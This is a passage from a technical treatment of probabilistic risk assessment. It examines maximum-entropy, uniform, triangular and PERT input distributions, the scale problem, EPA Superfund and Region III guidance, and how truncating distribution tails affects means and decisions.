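Suppose the assessor knows the averages c₁, c₂ and so on of some functions g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on. To fix the mean, we use g₁(x) = x. To fix the variance as well, we add g₂(x) = x². The density must also have a total area of 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers deals with these conditions by adding each of them to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number λ:

L = −∫ f ln f dx + λ₀(∫ f dx − 1) + Σ λₖ(∫ gₖ f dx − cₖ)

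At the maximum, a tiny change in the height of f at any point x leaves L unchanged. Differentiating with respect to f(x) gives

−ln f(x) − 1 + λ₀ + Σ λₖgₖ(x) = 0

and therefore

f(x) = C exp[λ₁g₁(x) + λ₂g₂(x) + …]

The constant C makes the area under the density equal to 1, and we choose the other λs so that the averages match their required values. If a density of this form meets the constraints, no other density that meets them has as much entropy, because a mixture of two different distributions always has higher entropy than the average of their entropies.

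Three familiar distributions follow from this formula:

- If we know only the bounds a and b, there are no functions gₖ. The density is constant at 1/(b − a), which is the uniform distribution.
- If the quantity is positive and has a known mean m, the density is C exp(λ₁x). The area is finite only if λ₁ is negative, and the mean is right only if λ₁ = −1/m. This gives the exponential distribution, (1/m) exp(−x/m).
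- If the quantity can take any value and has a known mean and variance, the exponent is a quadratic, λ₁x + λ₂x². Completing the square turns this into the normal distribution.

If we know the mean and variance of the logarithm of a positive quantity, the same steps lead to the lognormal.

Some published tables of these results contain mistakes. Mishra takes a table from Milton Harr's 1987 textbook that assigns a beta distribution to a quantity with a known range, mean and standard deviation. The correct density is C exp(λ₁x + λ₂x²) within the range and zero outside it. This is often a normal curve with its ends cut off. If the standard deviation is larger than that of a uniform distribution over the same range, λ₂ is positive and the curve is higher at the ends than in the middle. A beta density between 0 and 1 has the form C xᵖ(1 − x)^q, so its logarithm contains ln x and ln(1 − x) instead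 of x and x². Maximum entropy would give a beta distribution if the assessor knew the averages of those two logarithms, but assessors hardly ever do.

The error can matter in the tails. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the matching beta distribution puts about 0.2 per cent of the probability above 0.95. The maximum-entropy distribution puts 0.8 per cent there, more than three times as much.

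Harr's table also pairs a minimum, maximum and mode with the triangular distribution, and a mean rate of occurrence with the Poisson distribution. These are not maximum-entropy choices either. For a count of events with a known mean, the distribution with the greatest entropy is the geometric, in which each count is less likely than the one before by a fixed factor. If the mean is one accident a year, the probability of five or more in a year is 3.1 per cent under the geometric and 0.4 per cent under the Poisson. The Poisson is still the better choice if accidents happen independently at a constant rate, but the reason is then how the accidents occur, not maximum entropy.

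### What EPA recommends

EPA's clearest support for maximum entropy is a footnote in Appendix B of its Superfund manual, *RAGS Volume 3 Part A ~ Process for Conducting Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001). The footnote accompanies a table of "preliminary distributions", which assessors can use in an early simulation to find out which inputs matter before anyone collects more data. EPA describes the distributions as "based in part on maximum entropy concepts" and says that the approach is a quick way to define distributions that maximise uncertainty, but that their credibility depends on accurate, unbiased information.

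EPA's suggestions follow the maximum entropy rule only in part. EPA pairs bounds with the uniform and a mean and standard deviation with the normal, as Jaynes would. If the assessor has bounds as well as a mean and standard deviation, EPA suggests the lognormal or the Johnson SB (a transformed normal that stays within fixed bounds), neither of which has the greatest entropy under those constraints. For a known mean and one percentile, EPA suggests an exponential with its single parameter set by the mean, which leaves the percentile unused. EPA recommends the uniform for someone who has a minimum, a maximum "and the assumption that each value is equally likely". It thus treats equal likelihood as a further assumption, whereas Laplace would have said that it follows from knowing nothing more.

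A later table in the same Superfund appendix lists strategies for assessors with different amounts of information, but does not include maximum entropy. For an assessor with only one statistic, the appendix recommends expert judgement, case by case. However, if that statistic is the mean of a positive quantity, Jaynes's rule gives an immediate answer.

EPA's *Guiding Principles* appendix on choosing distributions does not mention maximum entropy. It allows uniform and log-uniform shapes, among others, for rough work, and notes "some controversy" about using them without data. Christopher Frey's summary of the New York workshop, in EPA's report, does not mention maximum entropy either.

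Lambert, Matalas and colleagues (1994), in *Selection of Probability Distributions in Characterizing Risk of Extreme Events*, argue that analysts can, and often should, assess the tail of a distribution separately from its central values. This advice fits poorly with the usual form of the maximum-entropy method, because when a distribution is built from a mean and standard deviation, those two numbers also determine its tail.

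An assessor can therefore cite EPA to support using the method in screening, but could not easily justify citing EPA for a maximum-entropy input that determines the final result.

### The argument for the rule

Jaynes's case, applied to a risk model, has four premises:

1. The assessor should use a single distribution for the quantity.
2. That distribution should agree with everything the assessor knows, stated as constraints such as bounds and averages.
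3. It should contain no further information.
4. Of all the distributions that meet the constraints, the one with the greatest entropy contains the least further information.

Critics of maximum entropy have attacked the use of entropy to measure information, the assumption that assessors have suitable constraints, and the insistence on a single distribution. Hardly anyone objects to the idea that an input shouldn't contain invented knowledge.

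### The choice of scale

The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the scale used to measure it. A uniform distribution of width w has an entropy of ln w, so switching from kilograms to grams adds ln 1,000. This switch adds the same amount to every candidate distribution, so it does not affect which one has the greatest entropy. Switching from a quantity to its logarithm can change which one does, because the entropy of ln x equals the entropy of x minus the average of ln x, and that average differs from one candidate to the next.

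Suppose we know only that the annual probability of some disaster is between one in a million and one in a hundred. If we apply the rule to the probability itself, we get a uniform distribution. If we apply it to the logarithm of the probability, we get a log-uniform distribution, which treats each factor of ten as equally likely. We could also describe the risk as a return period, the average number of years between disasters, which is one divided by the annual probability. It lies between 100 and a million years, and the rule makes it uniform over that range. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the results are:

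| Scale on which the distribution is flat | Mean annual probability | Median | Chance that it is above 1 in 1,000 | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 90% | $5.0 million |
| Logarithm of the probability | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 25% | $1.1 million |
| Return period | 0.0000092 | 0.0000020 | 0.09% | $9,200 |

The highest expected loss is more than 500 times the lowest, although all three rows are based on the same statement about the range. This is a serious problem for a rule whose appeal is that people with the same information get the same answer.

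Practitioners usually choose the scale by a rule of thumb. Mishra recommends the log-uniform if an input covers a large range, such as several orders of magnitude. This is sensible, because a uniform distribution from one in a million to one in a hundred implies about a 90 per cent chance that the true value is above one in a thousand, and few people who give that range would be so sure. But their doubt reflects knowledge about the probability besides its range, and that knowledge justifies the log-uniform.

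The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known version of the problem in 1889. It is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. If we fix one end of the chord and choose the other uniformly around the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If we choose the chord's distance from the centre uniformly along a radius, it is 1/2. If we choose its midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle, it is 1/4. All three methods treat the possibilities as equally likely, and the phrase "at random" does not specify which method to use.

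The same thing can happen in a risk model that involves no logarithms. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked the members of a risk analysis mailing list about the product of two numbers, given only that one was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied said only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic approach, mostly a Monte Carlo calculation with two uniform inputs, and two suggested a uniform distribution for the product itself.

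Both probabilistic answers follow from the principle of insufficient reason, but they disagree. The probability that the product exceeds 0.18 is 2.6 per cent if the inputs are independent and uniform, but 14 per cent if the product itself is uniform. Ferson points out that nothing in the question justifies concentrating the probability in the middle of the range, as the Monte Carlo answer does. Maximum entropy also automatically assumes that the inputs are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the probability would be 11 per cent instead of 2.6.

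### Where the constraints come from

Jaynes developed the rule for physics, where a laboratory can measure the average energy of a huge number of molecules very precisely. Risk assessors rarely have averages that precise. The mean of nine PCB measurements is an estimate, but an assessor who enters it as a constraint treats it as exact, so the resulting distribution does not reflect the uncertainty from the small sample.

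Assessors also usually know more than they put into the formula. Given only a mean tap water intake of 1.12 litres a day and the fact that intake is positive, the rule produces an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero. This distribution implies that more than 8 per cent of people drink less than a tenth of a litre a day, whereas under EPA's lognormal fewer than one in 10,000 do. It also puts the 99.9th percentile at 7.7 litres instead of 5.6. Anyone who looked at the curve would probably object that very low intakes are less common than moderate ones. The objection is useful because it reveals knowledge the assessor had left out, but it also means that the first distribution did not really describe what the assessor knew.

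The rule sometimes gives no answer. One worked example in the Superfund appendix concerns lead in the breast muscle of quail near a plating works. A lognormal fitted to the 62 measurements has a mean of 207 parts per million and a standard deviation of 626. If an assessor knows only these two numbers and that concentrations are positive, no maximum-entropy distribution exists, because a positive quantity has one only when the standard deviation is no larger than the mean. Otherwise, moving a smaller amount of probability further out can always raise the entropy slightly, so there is no maximum. If the assessor instead had the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm (4.175 and 1.522), the rule would give a lognormal, so the result depends on which summary of the data was published.

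Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a more technical objection in 1971. It applies to the die example if we expect to learn the die's long-run average. Beforehand, insufficient reason gives faces 3 and 4 a combined probability of one third. Maximum entropy lowers that probability to 28 per cent if the average turns out to be 4.5, and it also lowers it for every other average except exactly 3.5. So unless we were already certain that the average is 3.5, we expect the probability to fall and know that it cannot rise. By the ordinary rules of probability, it should have been lower from the start.

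Jaynes answered that the average restricts which distribution we may assign, and that we should not treat it as an event with its own probability. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the rule less useful to anyone unsure of the average, as risk assessors nearly always are. They would need a probability distribution over the possible averages, which his answer does not allow.

### Equal and unknown probabilities

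Ferson and colleagues reject the requirement to choose a single distribution. If we know only the minimum and maximum, they argue, we can truthfully say only that the probabilities are unknown. Using a uniform distribution means assuming that they are equal, which is a much stronger claim. Infinitely many distributions fit between the same bounds, and we have no evidence for choosing the uniform one. They propose carrying bounds on the distribution through the calculation instead.

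Body weight shows how much stronger the claim is. The Superfund appendix gives 30 and 180 kilograms as plausible limits for an adult. If we knew only these limits, the rule would give a uniform distribution, with half of all adults above 105 kilograms. Under EPA's illustrative normal curve, about 2 per cent are. The uniform distribution also errs in the unsafe direction. Heavier people get a smaller dose per kilogram from the same water, so the average dose is about a fifth too low. Raising the upper limit for weight to be more cautious would lower it further.

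Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that the distribution is meant to describe a state of knowledge, not the population. Jaynes interprets probability this way. In his view, someone who knows only the limits has no reason to expect a weight near 70 rather than one near 170. This is a fair answer if the input is a single unknown number, such as the average concentration at a site, and the distribution describes the assessor's uncertainty. Ferson also grants that a uniform or maximum-entropy distribution "may be reasonable" for a single underlying number.

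The reply does not work for distributions that describe variability. A distribution of body weight, for example, gives the share of people who weigh more than 105 kilograms. That share is a fact about the world, and an assessor cannot establish it from ignorance. Most of the inputs in EPA's advice describe variability, so the method's best defence does not cover them.

Even where the maximum entropy rule applies, decision makers need to know where its probabilities come from. In the first row of the table, the 90 per cent chance that the disaster's annual probability is above one in a thousand comes only from the range and the choice of scale. If an assessor reports that figure without explaining this, decision makers may mistake it for a finding.

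### Invariance and relative entropy

Jaynes proposed to solve the scale problem with symmetry. Suppose one person counts disasters per year and another counts them per century. If neither knows anything about how frequent disasters are, their distributions should have the same form. Only a density proportional to 1 divided by the rate meets this condition, and it is flat on a logarithmic scale. For a rare disaster, the annual rate and the annual probability are almost equal, so the argument favours the log-uniform row of the table. It also removes the conflict with the return period, because the return period is the reciprocal of the rate, and if one is flat on a logarithmic scale, so is the other.

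This is the best argument for the log-uniform, but the result still depends on the bounds. Without them, the density has infinite area, so it is not a probability distribution. Reducing the lower limit from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the mean from 0.0011 to 0.0006 and the median from 0.0001 to 0.000003, and few assessors could give evidence for one of these limits over the other. The symmetry argument also applies only to someone who knows nothing about the scale, and anyone who can set limits knows something about it.

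Other symmetry arguments give different distributions. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that Harold Jeffreys designed to give consistent results on every scale. Restricted to the same range, this prior has a mean of about 0.0034, three times that of the log-uniform. It also depends on how we plan to collect data, since the rule gives one prior for a fixed number of runs and another if we continue until the first accident.

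In 1973, Jaynes applied symmetry to Bertrand's problem of finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The circle's size and exact position are not specified, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is slightly larger or moved a little. Only 1/2 meets this requirement. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and the chord lengths matched the prediction well.

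The experiment shows that the symmetry describes tossed straws, but it doesn't settle what "at random" means for a chord made in another way. In 2015, Alon Drory showed that the same symmetry requirements can produce each of Bertrand's answers, depending on the procedure for selecting the chord. An assessor estimating an unknown annual probability is in a worse position than Jaynes was with the straws, because there is usually no physical procedure that selected the probability and no way to repeat it.

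Jaynes's other remedy was to change the definition of entropy. Relative entropy compares the density f with a reference density m:

h = −∫ f(x) ln[f(x)/m(x)] dx

If we change the scale, f and m change together and h stays the same, so everyone who uses the same reference gets the same answer, whatever scale they use. The solution is the earlier formula multiplied by m(x), or just m if the range is the only constraint. In the disaster example, a reference that is flat in the probability gives the uniform distribution, and one that is flat in its logarithm gives the log-uniform. The assessor has to choose m first, so the original problem of choosing a distribution remains.

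The choice of reference still matters after we add a constraint. If we also know that the mean annual probability is exactly 0.001, the median is 0.0007 with the first reference and 0.00009 with the second.

A reference distribution can be based on evidence. If records from similar facilities show how annual accident probabilities vary, the assessor can use that distribution as m. The rule is then useful because it changes m only as much as needed to fit what is known about this facility. But the records are surrogate data, so the assessor has to show that the facilities are similar enough.

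Without such records, it is better to try more than one scale. The Superfund appendix recommends running a separate simulation for each candidate distribution instead of giving the candidates made-up probabilities and mixing them in one run. EPA did not write this advice with maximum entropy in mind, but it fits this case. For the disaster, it would mean reporting expected losses of both $5.0 million and $1.1 million a year. If a safety measure costs $500,000 a year and would prevent the disaster, it is worth buying under either estimate. If it costs $3 million a year, the decision depends on the scale, which maximum entropy does not determine.

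## Uniform and triangular distributions, and cutting off tails

Assessors who have only a range, or a range and a best guess, often skip the entropy calculation and use a uniform or triangular distribution. Both need only numbers people can state in conversation. But both give zero probability to values outside the range, so using either one makes a strong claim about where the range ends.

For a quantity with a minimum a and a maximum b, the uniform distribution has

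density = 1/(b − a)
mean = (a + b)/2
variance = (b − a)²/12

The triangular distribution also needs a most likely value, or mode, m. Its density rises in a straight line from zero at a to a peak of 2/(b − a) at m, then falls in a straight line to zero at b:

density = 2(x − a)/[(b − a)(m − a)] for x between a and m
density = 2(b − x)/[(b − a)(b − m)] for x between m and b
mean = (a + m + b)/3
variance = (a² + m² + b² − am − ab − bm)/18

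Mishra recommends a uniform distribution when physical arguments, experts or past data establish a range but little else, and a triangular distribution when there is also a most likely value. Mishra's examples come from safety studies for Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear waste repository in Nevada. Analysts used a uniform distribution for the number of farms in the area that a leak might affect, and a triangular distribution for the percentage of fuel casings that had failed at the outset.

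A uniform distribution from 0 to 100 implies that 99 is as likely as 50 and that 101 is impossible. Under a triangular distribution with the same ends, 99 is rare, but 101 is still impossible. The range also largely determines the standard deviation, which is always 29 per cent of the range's width for a uniform distribution and between 20 and 24 per cent for a triangular one. To express more doubt than this, an assessor has to widen the range.

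Measurements are a poor guide to where the ends should be. If an assessor has nine measurements and uses the lowest and highest as the minimum and maximum, a tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of falling below the minimum and a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the maximum, as with the new records in the air exchange example. It therefore has a 2 in 10 chance of falling outside the range.

Judgement can miss the ends of a distribution too. One expert at the New York workshop described an assessment that relied on facility operators to predict releases of a contaminant. According to EPA's report, the operators missed "blips" that later turned out to be 20 to 30 per cent of the distribution. A maximum based on their predictions would presumably have been too low.

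*Common Probability Distributions*, an appendix to the US Government Accountability Office's guide to cost estimates, describes the triangular distribution as intuitive. It names "the absoluteness of the end points" as a drawback, but adds that this is not a limitation in practice because the distribution is used in a simulation. That is reasonable for a budget that adds up dozens of items, since the total depends little on the exact maximum of any one of them. The argument is weak if one input dominates the result, because the simulation can never draw a value above the maximum set for that input, however many rounds it runs.

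### The Region III rule

*Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* is guidance from EPA's Region III office in Philadelphia for assessments of hazardous waste sites. Region III expects assessors to use peer-reviewed literature and site data whenever possible. It accepts professional judgement "only as a last resort", and then only as a triangular or uniform distribution.

The online version is easy to misdate because its reference list includes documents from 2000 and 2011. The Air Force's *Methods to Quantify Uncertainty in Human Health Risk Assessment*, a draft handbook for managers of clean-up projects, dates the guidance to February 1994 and gives its document number as EPA903-F-94-001. The guidance also cites a paper submitted to a journal in May 1993 as still in press, which is consistent with that date. The rule is therefore three years older than EPA's national policy. EPA's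 *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* was still on the agency's website in January 2021, according to an archived copy.

Region III does not explain why it allows only these two shapes, but it is cautious about Monte Carlo analysis in general because the tails of the results, which matter most to regulators, are very sensitive to the shapes of the inputs. Another reason is that the software of the time treated uncertainty as if it were variability. Region III's example of a "simply unknown" quantity is how often people trespass on a site.

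An estimate of trespassing shows what the rule might prevent. Suppose a consultant for the company that has to pay for a clean-up guesses that trespassers visit on 20 days a year. Without the rule, the consultant could enter a lognormal with a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. Its 95th percentile is 33 days, and it looks just like a curve fitted to survey data. Under the rule, the consultant has to state a minimum and a maximum. If these are 0 and 100 days, the 95th percentile is 80 days for a triangular distribution that peaks at 20 and 95 days for a uniform distribution.

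The reviewer can also question each number separately. A neighbour or a site guard could help answer "Why no more than 100 days?", but hardly anyone has a view about a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale.

However, the protection depends on the range. A triangular distribution from 10 to 30 days would also satisfy the rule, and its 95th percentile is only 27. Region III partly addresses this by requiring, before the simulation starts, a work plan that lists the input distributions and their sources. It also requires the traditional single-number estimate in every graph and table of results, so a decision maker can see whether the simulation's results are far from it. At one site where solvents had reached household wells, the single-number estimate of lifetime cancer risk was 1.14 in 1,000, which fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a 5,000-round simulation. Region III considered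 this appropriately protective.

The rule also applies only to exposure, because Region III uses a single number for toxicity unless EPA's research office has approved a distribution for it. Many exposure inputs have natural limits, such as 366 days a year for trespassing or 24 hours a day for showering, so a distribution with fixed ends does less harm here than for a quantity with no known maximum.

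EPA's national guidance is more permissive about opinion but gives uniform and triangular distributions a smaller role. In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA does not restrict the shape of a distribution based on expert judgement, and it suggests uniform and triangular distributions for rough work. It reasons that the range of a model's results generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes. EPA therefore warns against input ranges that are too narrow or unreasonably wide.

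### What a uniform distribution requires

Region III treats the uniform distribution as suitable for someone who knows little. Seiler and Alvarez (1996) disagree, arguing in *On the Selection of Distributions for Stochastic Variables* that many popular choices, including the uniform for a poorly known quantity, require far more knowledge than the analyst has.

Their criteria start with what the analyst knows about the nature of the quantity, and they also use the central limit theorem, which is behind EPA's argument for the lognormal. On these criteria, the uniform distribution needs a special justification because few processes produce one. The angle at which a spinner stops is uniform, and rounding errors are roughly uniform. But the sum of two independent uniform quantities with equal ranges is triangular, and the sum of three looks much like a bell curve. So when a quantity depends on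 several influences, its values are unlikely to be equally probable right up to a sharp limit.

The minimum and maximum are the hardest part of a distribution to know. An assessor with 30 measurements can estimate the mean fairly well, but no ordinary sample shows where the possible values stop. Anyone who enters a maximum is claiming to know the upper limit, even with a uniform distribution, which seems to assume little about the values in between.

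Seiler and Alvarez's criteria also require knowledge. Probably no one knows, for example, whether the frequency of trespassing is a product of many independent factors. Even an analyst who knew this would have to find a median and a spread, and a guess at the spread is harder to check than a guess at the maximum.

Seiler and Alvarez are right that a uniform distribution describes ignorance poorly. The Region III rule is easier to defend as a way of controlling opinions than as a description of what the assessor knows, because it makes the assessor state the opinion in numbers that a reviewer can challenge. Distributions chosen this way are good enough to find out whether an input matters. But if the input determines the 95th percentile of risk, the result depends on the claims that Seiler and Alvarez object to, and the assessor needs better evidence.

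A 1996 study by Hoffman, summarised by Mishra, compared different distributions in a variety of models and found that the choice made very little difference if an input's standard deviation was no more than about 30 per cent of its mean. Above that, Hoffman recommended distributions of the input's logarithm. For extreme values, the shape matters whatever the standard deviation. Adult body weight, at 22 per cent, is below the threshold, while tap water intake, at about 62 per cent, and any uniform distribution that starts at zero, at 58 per cent, are well above it.

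### The triangular distribution and maximum entropy

Harr's table is wrong to give the triangular as the maximum-entropy choice for a known minimum, maximum and mode. If the range has width w, the entropies are

uniform: ln w
triangular: ln w + ½ − ln 2 ≈ ln w − 0.19

The entropy of a triangular distribution does not depend on where its peak is. The uniform distribution satisfies the same constraints, because a mode is a value where the density is highest, and the uniform density is equally high across its range. The uniform also has more entropy than the triangular, so it is preferable under Jaynes's rule.

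Someone who names a most likely value may mean that it is more likely than all the others. Under this stricter reading, the rule doesn't select a distribution, because there is always another with higher entropy. For example, a mixture of 99 per cent uniform and 1 per cent triangular has a single peak at the right place, and its entropy is within 0.002 of the uniform's. Raising the uniform's share to 99.9 per cent increases the entropy, and further increases in that share keep raising it without reaching a maximum.

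The best guess alone therefore has almost no effect under maximum entropy, because it fixes where the peak is but not how far the peak rises above the rest of the curve. The triangular distribution adds the assumption that the density falls in straight lines from the peak to zero at the ends. An assessor may well believe that values near the ends are rare, but this is a further judgement that needs its own reasons.

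### A best guess of 0.05

The PERT distribution uses the same three numbers as the triangular but gives more weight to the best guess. Its name comes from the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, a scheduling method that the US Navy developed for its Polaris missile programme in the late 1950s. It is a type of beta distribution. As GAO notes, people in interviews usually cannot supply the shape parameters of a beta distribution. PERT calculates them from the minimum, mode and maximum:

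density proportional to (x − a)^(p − 1) × (b − x)^(q − 1)
p = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a)
q = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)
mean = (a + 4m + b)/6
variance = (mean − a)(b − mean)/7

Suppose an assessor needs the fraction of a chemical that passes through the skin. There are no measurements, the best guess is 0.05, and the only certain limits are 0 and 1. The uniform ignores the best guess, and the triangular and PERT both peak at it:

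| Distribution | Mean | Median | Chance below 0.05 | Chance above 0.5 | Chance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Triangular | 0.35 | 0.31 | 5% | 26% | 1% |
| PERT | 0.20 | 0.17 | 15% | 5% | 0.002% |

The dose is proportional to the fraction absorbed, so the average dose is 4 times the dose at the best guess with PERT, 7 times with the triangular and 10 times with the uniform. An assessor asked for the average absorption would probably give a number near 0.05, and certainly not the triangular's 0.35.

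The column for the chance below 0.05 shows what went wrong. In a triangular distribution, the probability below the mode is always (m − a)/(b − a), the same as in a uniform distribution with the same ends. If an assessor gives a best guess of 0.05 on a range from 0 to 1, the triangular distribution therefore assigns a 95 per cent chance to higher values, which few people who offer a best guess intend.

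The upper end affects the mean far more than the best guess does. Doubling the best guess to 0.10 raises the triangular mean only from 0.35 to 0.37, but halving the upper end to 0.5 lowers it to 0.18. Although the PERT formula gives the best guess four times the weight of either end, doubling the best guess raises the PERT mean only from 0.20 to 0.23, while halving the upper end lowers it to 0.12. With an upper end of 0.2, the means are close, at 0.10 for the uniform, 0.083 for the triangular and 0.067 for PERT.

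This supports EPA's view that ranges matter more than shapes, and its warning about unreasonably wide ranges. A maximum of 1 is correct, but it is a bad end point for a triangular distribution because the assessor does not seriously expect values near it. If the assessor uses a smaller maximum, Seiler and Alvarez's objection applies again, because the assessor then has to know that nothing lies above, say, 0.2. Experts also often state ranges that are too narrow.

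The factor of 4 in the PERT formula is a convention. A weight of 2 would give a mean of 0.275, and a weight of 10 would give 0.125. An assessor who chose PERT because its mean looked reasonable would in effect be using a belief about the mean, which would be clearer if stated directly.

Mishra suggests a log-triangular distribution if the uncertainty is large and lopsided or covers several orders of magnitude. Its minimum must be above zero, and the choice of minimum can greatly affect the mean. With a peak at 0.05 on the log scale and a maximum of 1, lowering the minimum from 0.001 to one in a million roughly halves the mean, from 0.088 to 0.045. The same change hardly affects the mean of a triangular distribution on the ordinary scale.

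The effect grows when a model multiplies several such inputs. Suppose three independent fractions each have a best guess of 0.05 and a range from 0 to 1. The product of the best guesses is 0.000125. The mean of the product is 0.008 with PERT distributions, 0.043 with triangular ones and 0.125 with uniform ones. Without any new evidence, these means are 64, 343 and 1,000 times the product of the best guesses.

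It can also distort comparisons. Suppose two chemicals both have a best guess of 0.05, but researchers have studied one well enough to limit its range to between 0 and 0.1. Its triangular mean is 0.05, while the unstudied chemical's is 0.35. Ranking by the mean would make the unstudied chemical look seven times worse. There may be good reasons to be more careful with an unstudied chemical, but the decision maker should know that the factor of seven comes from the choice of range and shape.

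### Truncation

Many standard distributions have no upper limit, and a simulation can draw values from them that nobody believes. An assessor can prevent this by truncating the distribution, which means cutting it off at a chosen value and rescaling the rest so that the total probability is still 1. If the original density is f(x) and its cumulative curve is F(x), then cutting it off below L and above U gives

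density = f(x)/[F(U) − F(L)] for x between L and U

and zero elsewhere. The probability that was outside the limits is spread over the values inside in proportion to their original density.

Most experts at the New York workshop seemed to see truncation as a last resort "fraught with imperfections", according to the summary by the chair, Christopher Frey, but the fuller record in EPA's report describes mixed opinions. One expert noted that assessors commonly cut distributions off at two or three standard deviations, for example to avoid generating 1,500-pound people. Another thought that truncation clearly has a role if there is a strong scientific or engineering basis for the limit, as with a room's air exchange rate, which will not exceed a certain level.

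Others saw the need to truncate as a sign that the assessor had chosen the wrong distribution. One asked whether truncating a lognormal invalidates the reasons for choosing it. Participants suggested looking for a distribution with a thinner tail instead.

The body-weight example partly supports both sides. A weight of 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms) is 38 standard deviations above the mean of EPA's illustrative normal curve. Even a lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation would practically never produce it. If a simulation contains 1,500-pound people, the distribution is wrong, and truncating it would hide the error without correcting the rest of the curve.

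The lower end of the same normal curve is a better case for truncation because it produces impossibly light adults, who get some of the highest doses. The average dose is also mathematically undefined under this curve, because the dose equation divides by weights that can be arbitrarily close to zero. Cutting the curve off at 30 and 180 kilograms, the limits in EPA's Superfund manual, has an obvious physical justification. It removes only 0.4 per cent of the probability and raises the mean weight by only 0.2 kilograms.

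The lognormal for the absorbed fraction in the first section, however, had a median of 0.5 and about 8 per cent of its probability above 1. Truncating it at 1 would move that 8 per cent to lower values, but the assessor would have no reason to keep the lognormal shape for the rest. A beta distribution already lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no truncation.

Truncating a lognormal can undermine the reason for choosing it. If the assessor chose it because the quantity is a product of many independent factors, a cut-off implies that something prevents the factors from all being high together. The theory then no longer describes the tail, although it may still describe the middle. This problem does not arise if the assessor chose the lognormal only because it fitted the data.

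Some participants thought truncation was usually unnecessary. The probability beyond a plausible limit may be so small that a simulation of a few thousand rounds never produces such a value. Even if it does, one odd input may not lead to an extreme result. Truncation can also change the mean and the spread. One expert concluded that it was "nitpicking" that could cause more problems than it solved.

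### What truncation does to the mean

Truncation can be a trivial adjustment for one input and a major one for another. For a lognormal, the effect of cutting off the upper tail follows from a simple formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm, and let the cut-off be z standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. Then

new mean/old mean = Φ(z − s)/Φ(z)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The denominator is the share of the probability that remains, and the numerator is the share of the original mean that comes from values below the cut-off.

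Suppose s is 2. The value at the 95th percentile is then about 27 times the median. To cut off the top 5 per cent, we set z = 1.645, and the ratio is

Φ(−0.355)/0.95 = 0.361/0.95 = 0.38

The mean falls by 62 per cent. If we cut off only the top 1 per cent, z is 2.326, the ratio is 0.628/0.99 = 0.63, and the mean falls by 37 per cent. Even removing the top 0.1 per cent lowers it by 14 per cent. The median falls much less, by 12 per cent in the first case and 2.5 per cent in the second.

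The same calculation for some of the earlier examples gives much smaller effects where the spread is small:

| Input | Fall in the mean if the top 5% is cut | Fall if the top 1% is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Adult body weight (normal) | 2% | 0.6% |
| Tap water intake (lognormal, s = 0.575) | 10% | 3% |
| Lead in quail near the plating works (lognormal, s = 1.522) | 42% | 20% |
| Lognormal with s = 2 | 62% | 37% |

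The expert's description of truncation as nitpicking is right for body weight, and nearly right for tap water if the cut is at the 99th percentile. For the inputs in the last two rows of the table, the cut-off is one of the most important assumptions in the model.

Suppose, for example, that the yearly loss from some hazard is lognormal with a median of $1 million and s = 2. The mean loss is $7.4 million. It falls to $4.7 million if the assessor cuts off the top 1 per cent of losses, and to $2.8 million if the assessor cuts off the top 5 per cent, which are those above $27 million. A safety measure that prevents the loss and costs $4 million a year is worth buying in the first two cases but not in the third. An assessor who removed losses above $27 million as unrealistic would therefore have ruled out the measure, perhaps without noticing.

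Physical limits seldom determine where to cut in such cases. The concentration of lead in a quail cannot exceed a million parts per million, but truncating the fitted lognormal there changes practically nothing, because almost none of its probability is that high. A cut at the 99th percentile, about 2,200 parts per million, lowers the mean by a fifth, and an assessor would need evidence about quail and lead to defend it. A cut that affects the results is likely to rest on judgement, which is why participants in New York wanted assessors to explain and justify such judgements to decision-makers.

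If the mean comes from good data, the assessor can also choose new parameters so that the truncated distribution keeps that mean but excludes implausible values. This does not help if the mean was calculated from the fitted curve, as it often is when there are few measurements.

*Sensitivity Analysis*, the appendix to the Superfund manual, describes how to test whether a cut-off matters. The assessor takes the simulated rounds with the highest risks, such as those above the 90th percentile, and checks whether different inputs affect the results most there than in the simulation as a whole. If so, EPA recommends looking more closely at the upper tails and truncation limits of those inputs.

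It helps to run the simulation without truncation first, because the assessor can then compare several cut-offs using a single simulation. For each cut-off, the assessor drops the rounds in which the input was above it and recalculates the results from the remaining rounds. The assessor cannot recover the untruncated results from a simulation with a truncated input, because it contains no rounds above the limit.

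If the results change a lot, neither version is safe to report alone. With s = 2, the top 5 per cent of the distribution contributes 64 per cent of the mean, and a sample of 50 measurements would have only two or three values there. Keeping the whole tail relies on the lognormal formula where there are hardly any data, while removing it assumes that large values never happen. For an input like this, it is better to assess the tail separately from the central values, as Lambert and colleagues advise.

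## Distributions built from expert judgement

When there are no usable data, an assessor can ask an expert. Principle 6 of EPA's *Guiding Principles* allows the assessor to turn the expert's answer into an input distribution, or to use it to choose a few plausible scenarios and run the model separately for each.

EPA warns that a distribution based mainly on opinion may have "considerable bias". It is also concerned that readers who don't know where such a distribution came from may trust it as much as one based on measurements. The assessor therefore has to document the judgement and, if it appreciably affects the result, highlight it in the discussion of uncertainty. EPA thinks expert distributions may be particularly useful in an early sensitivity analysis.

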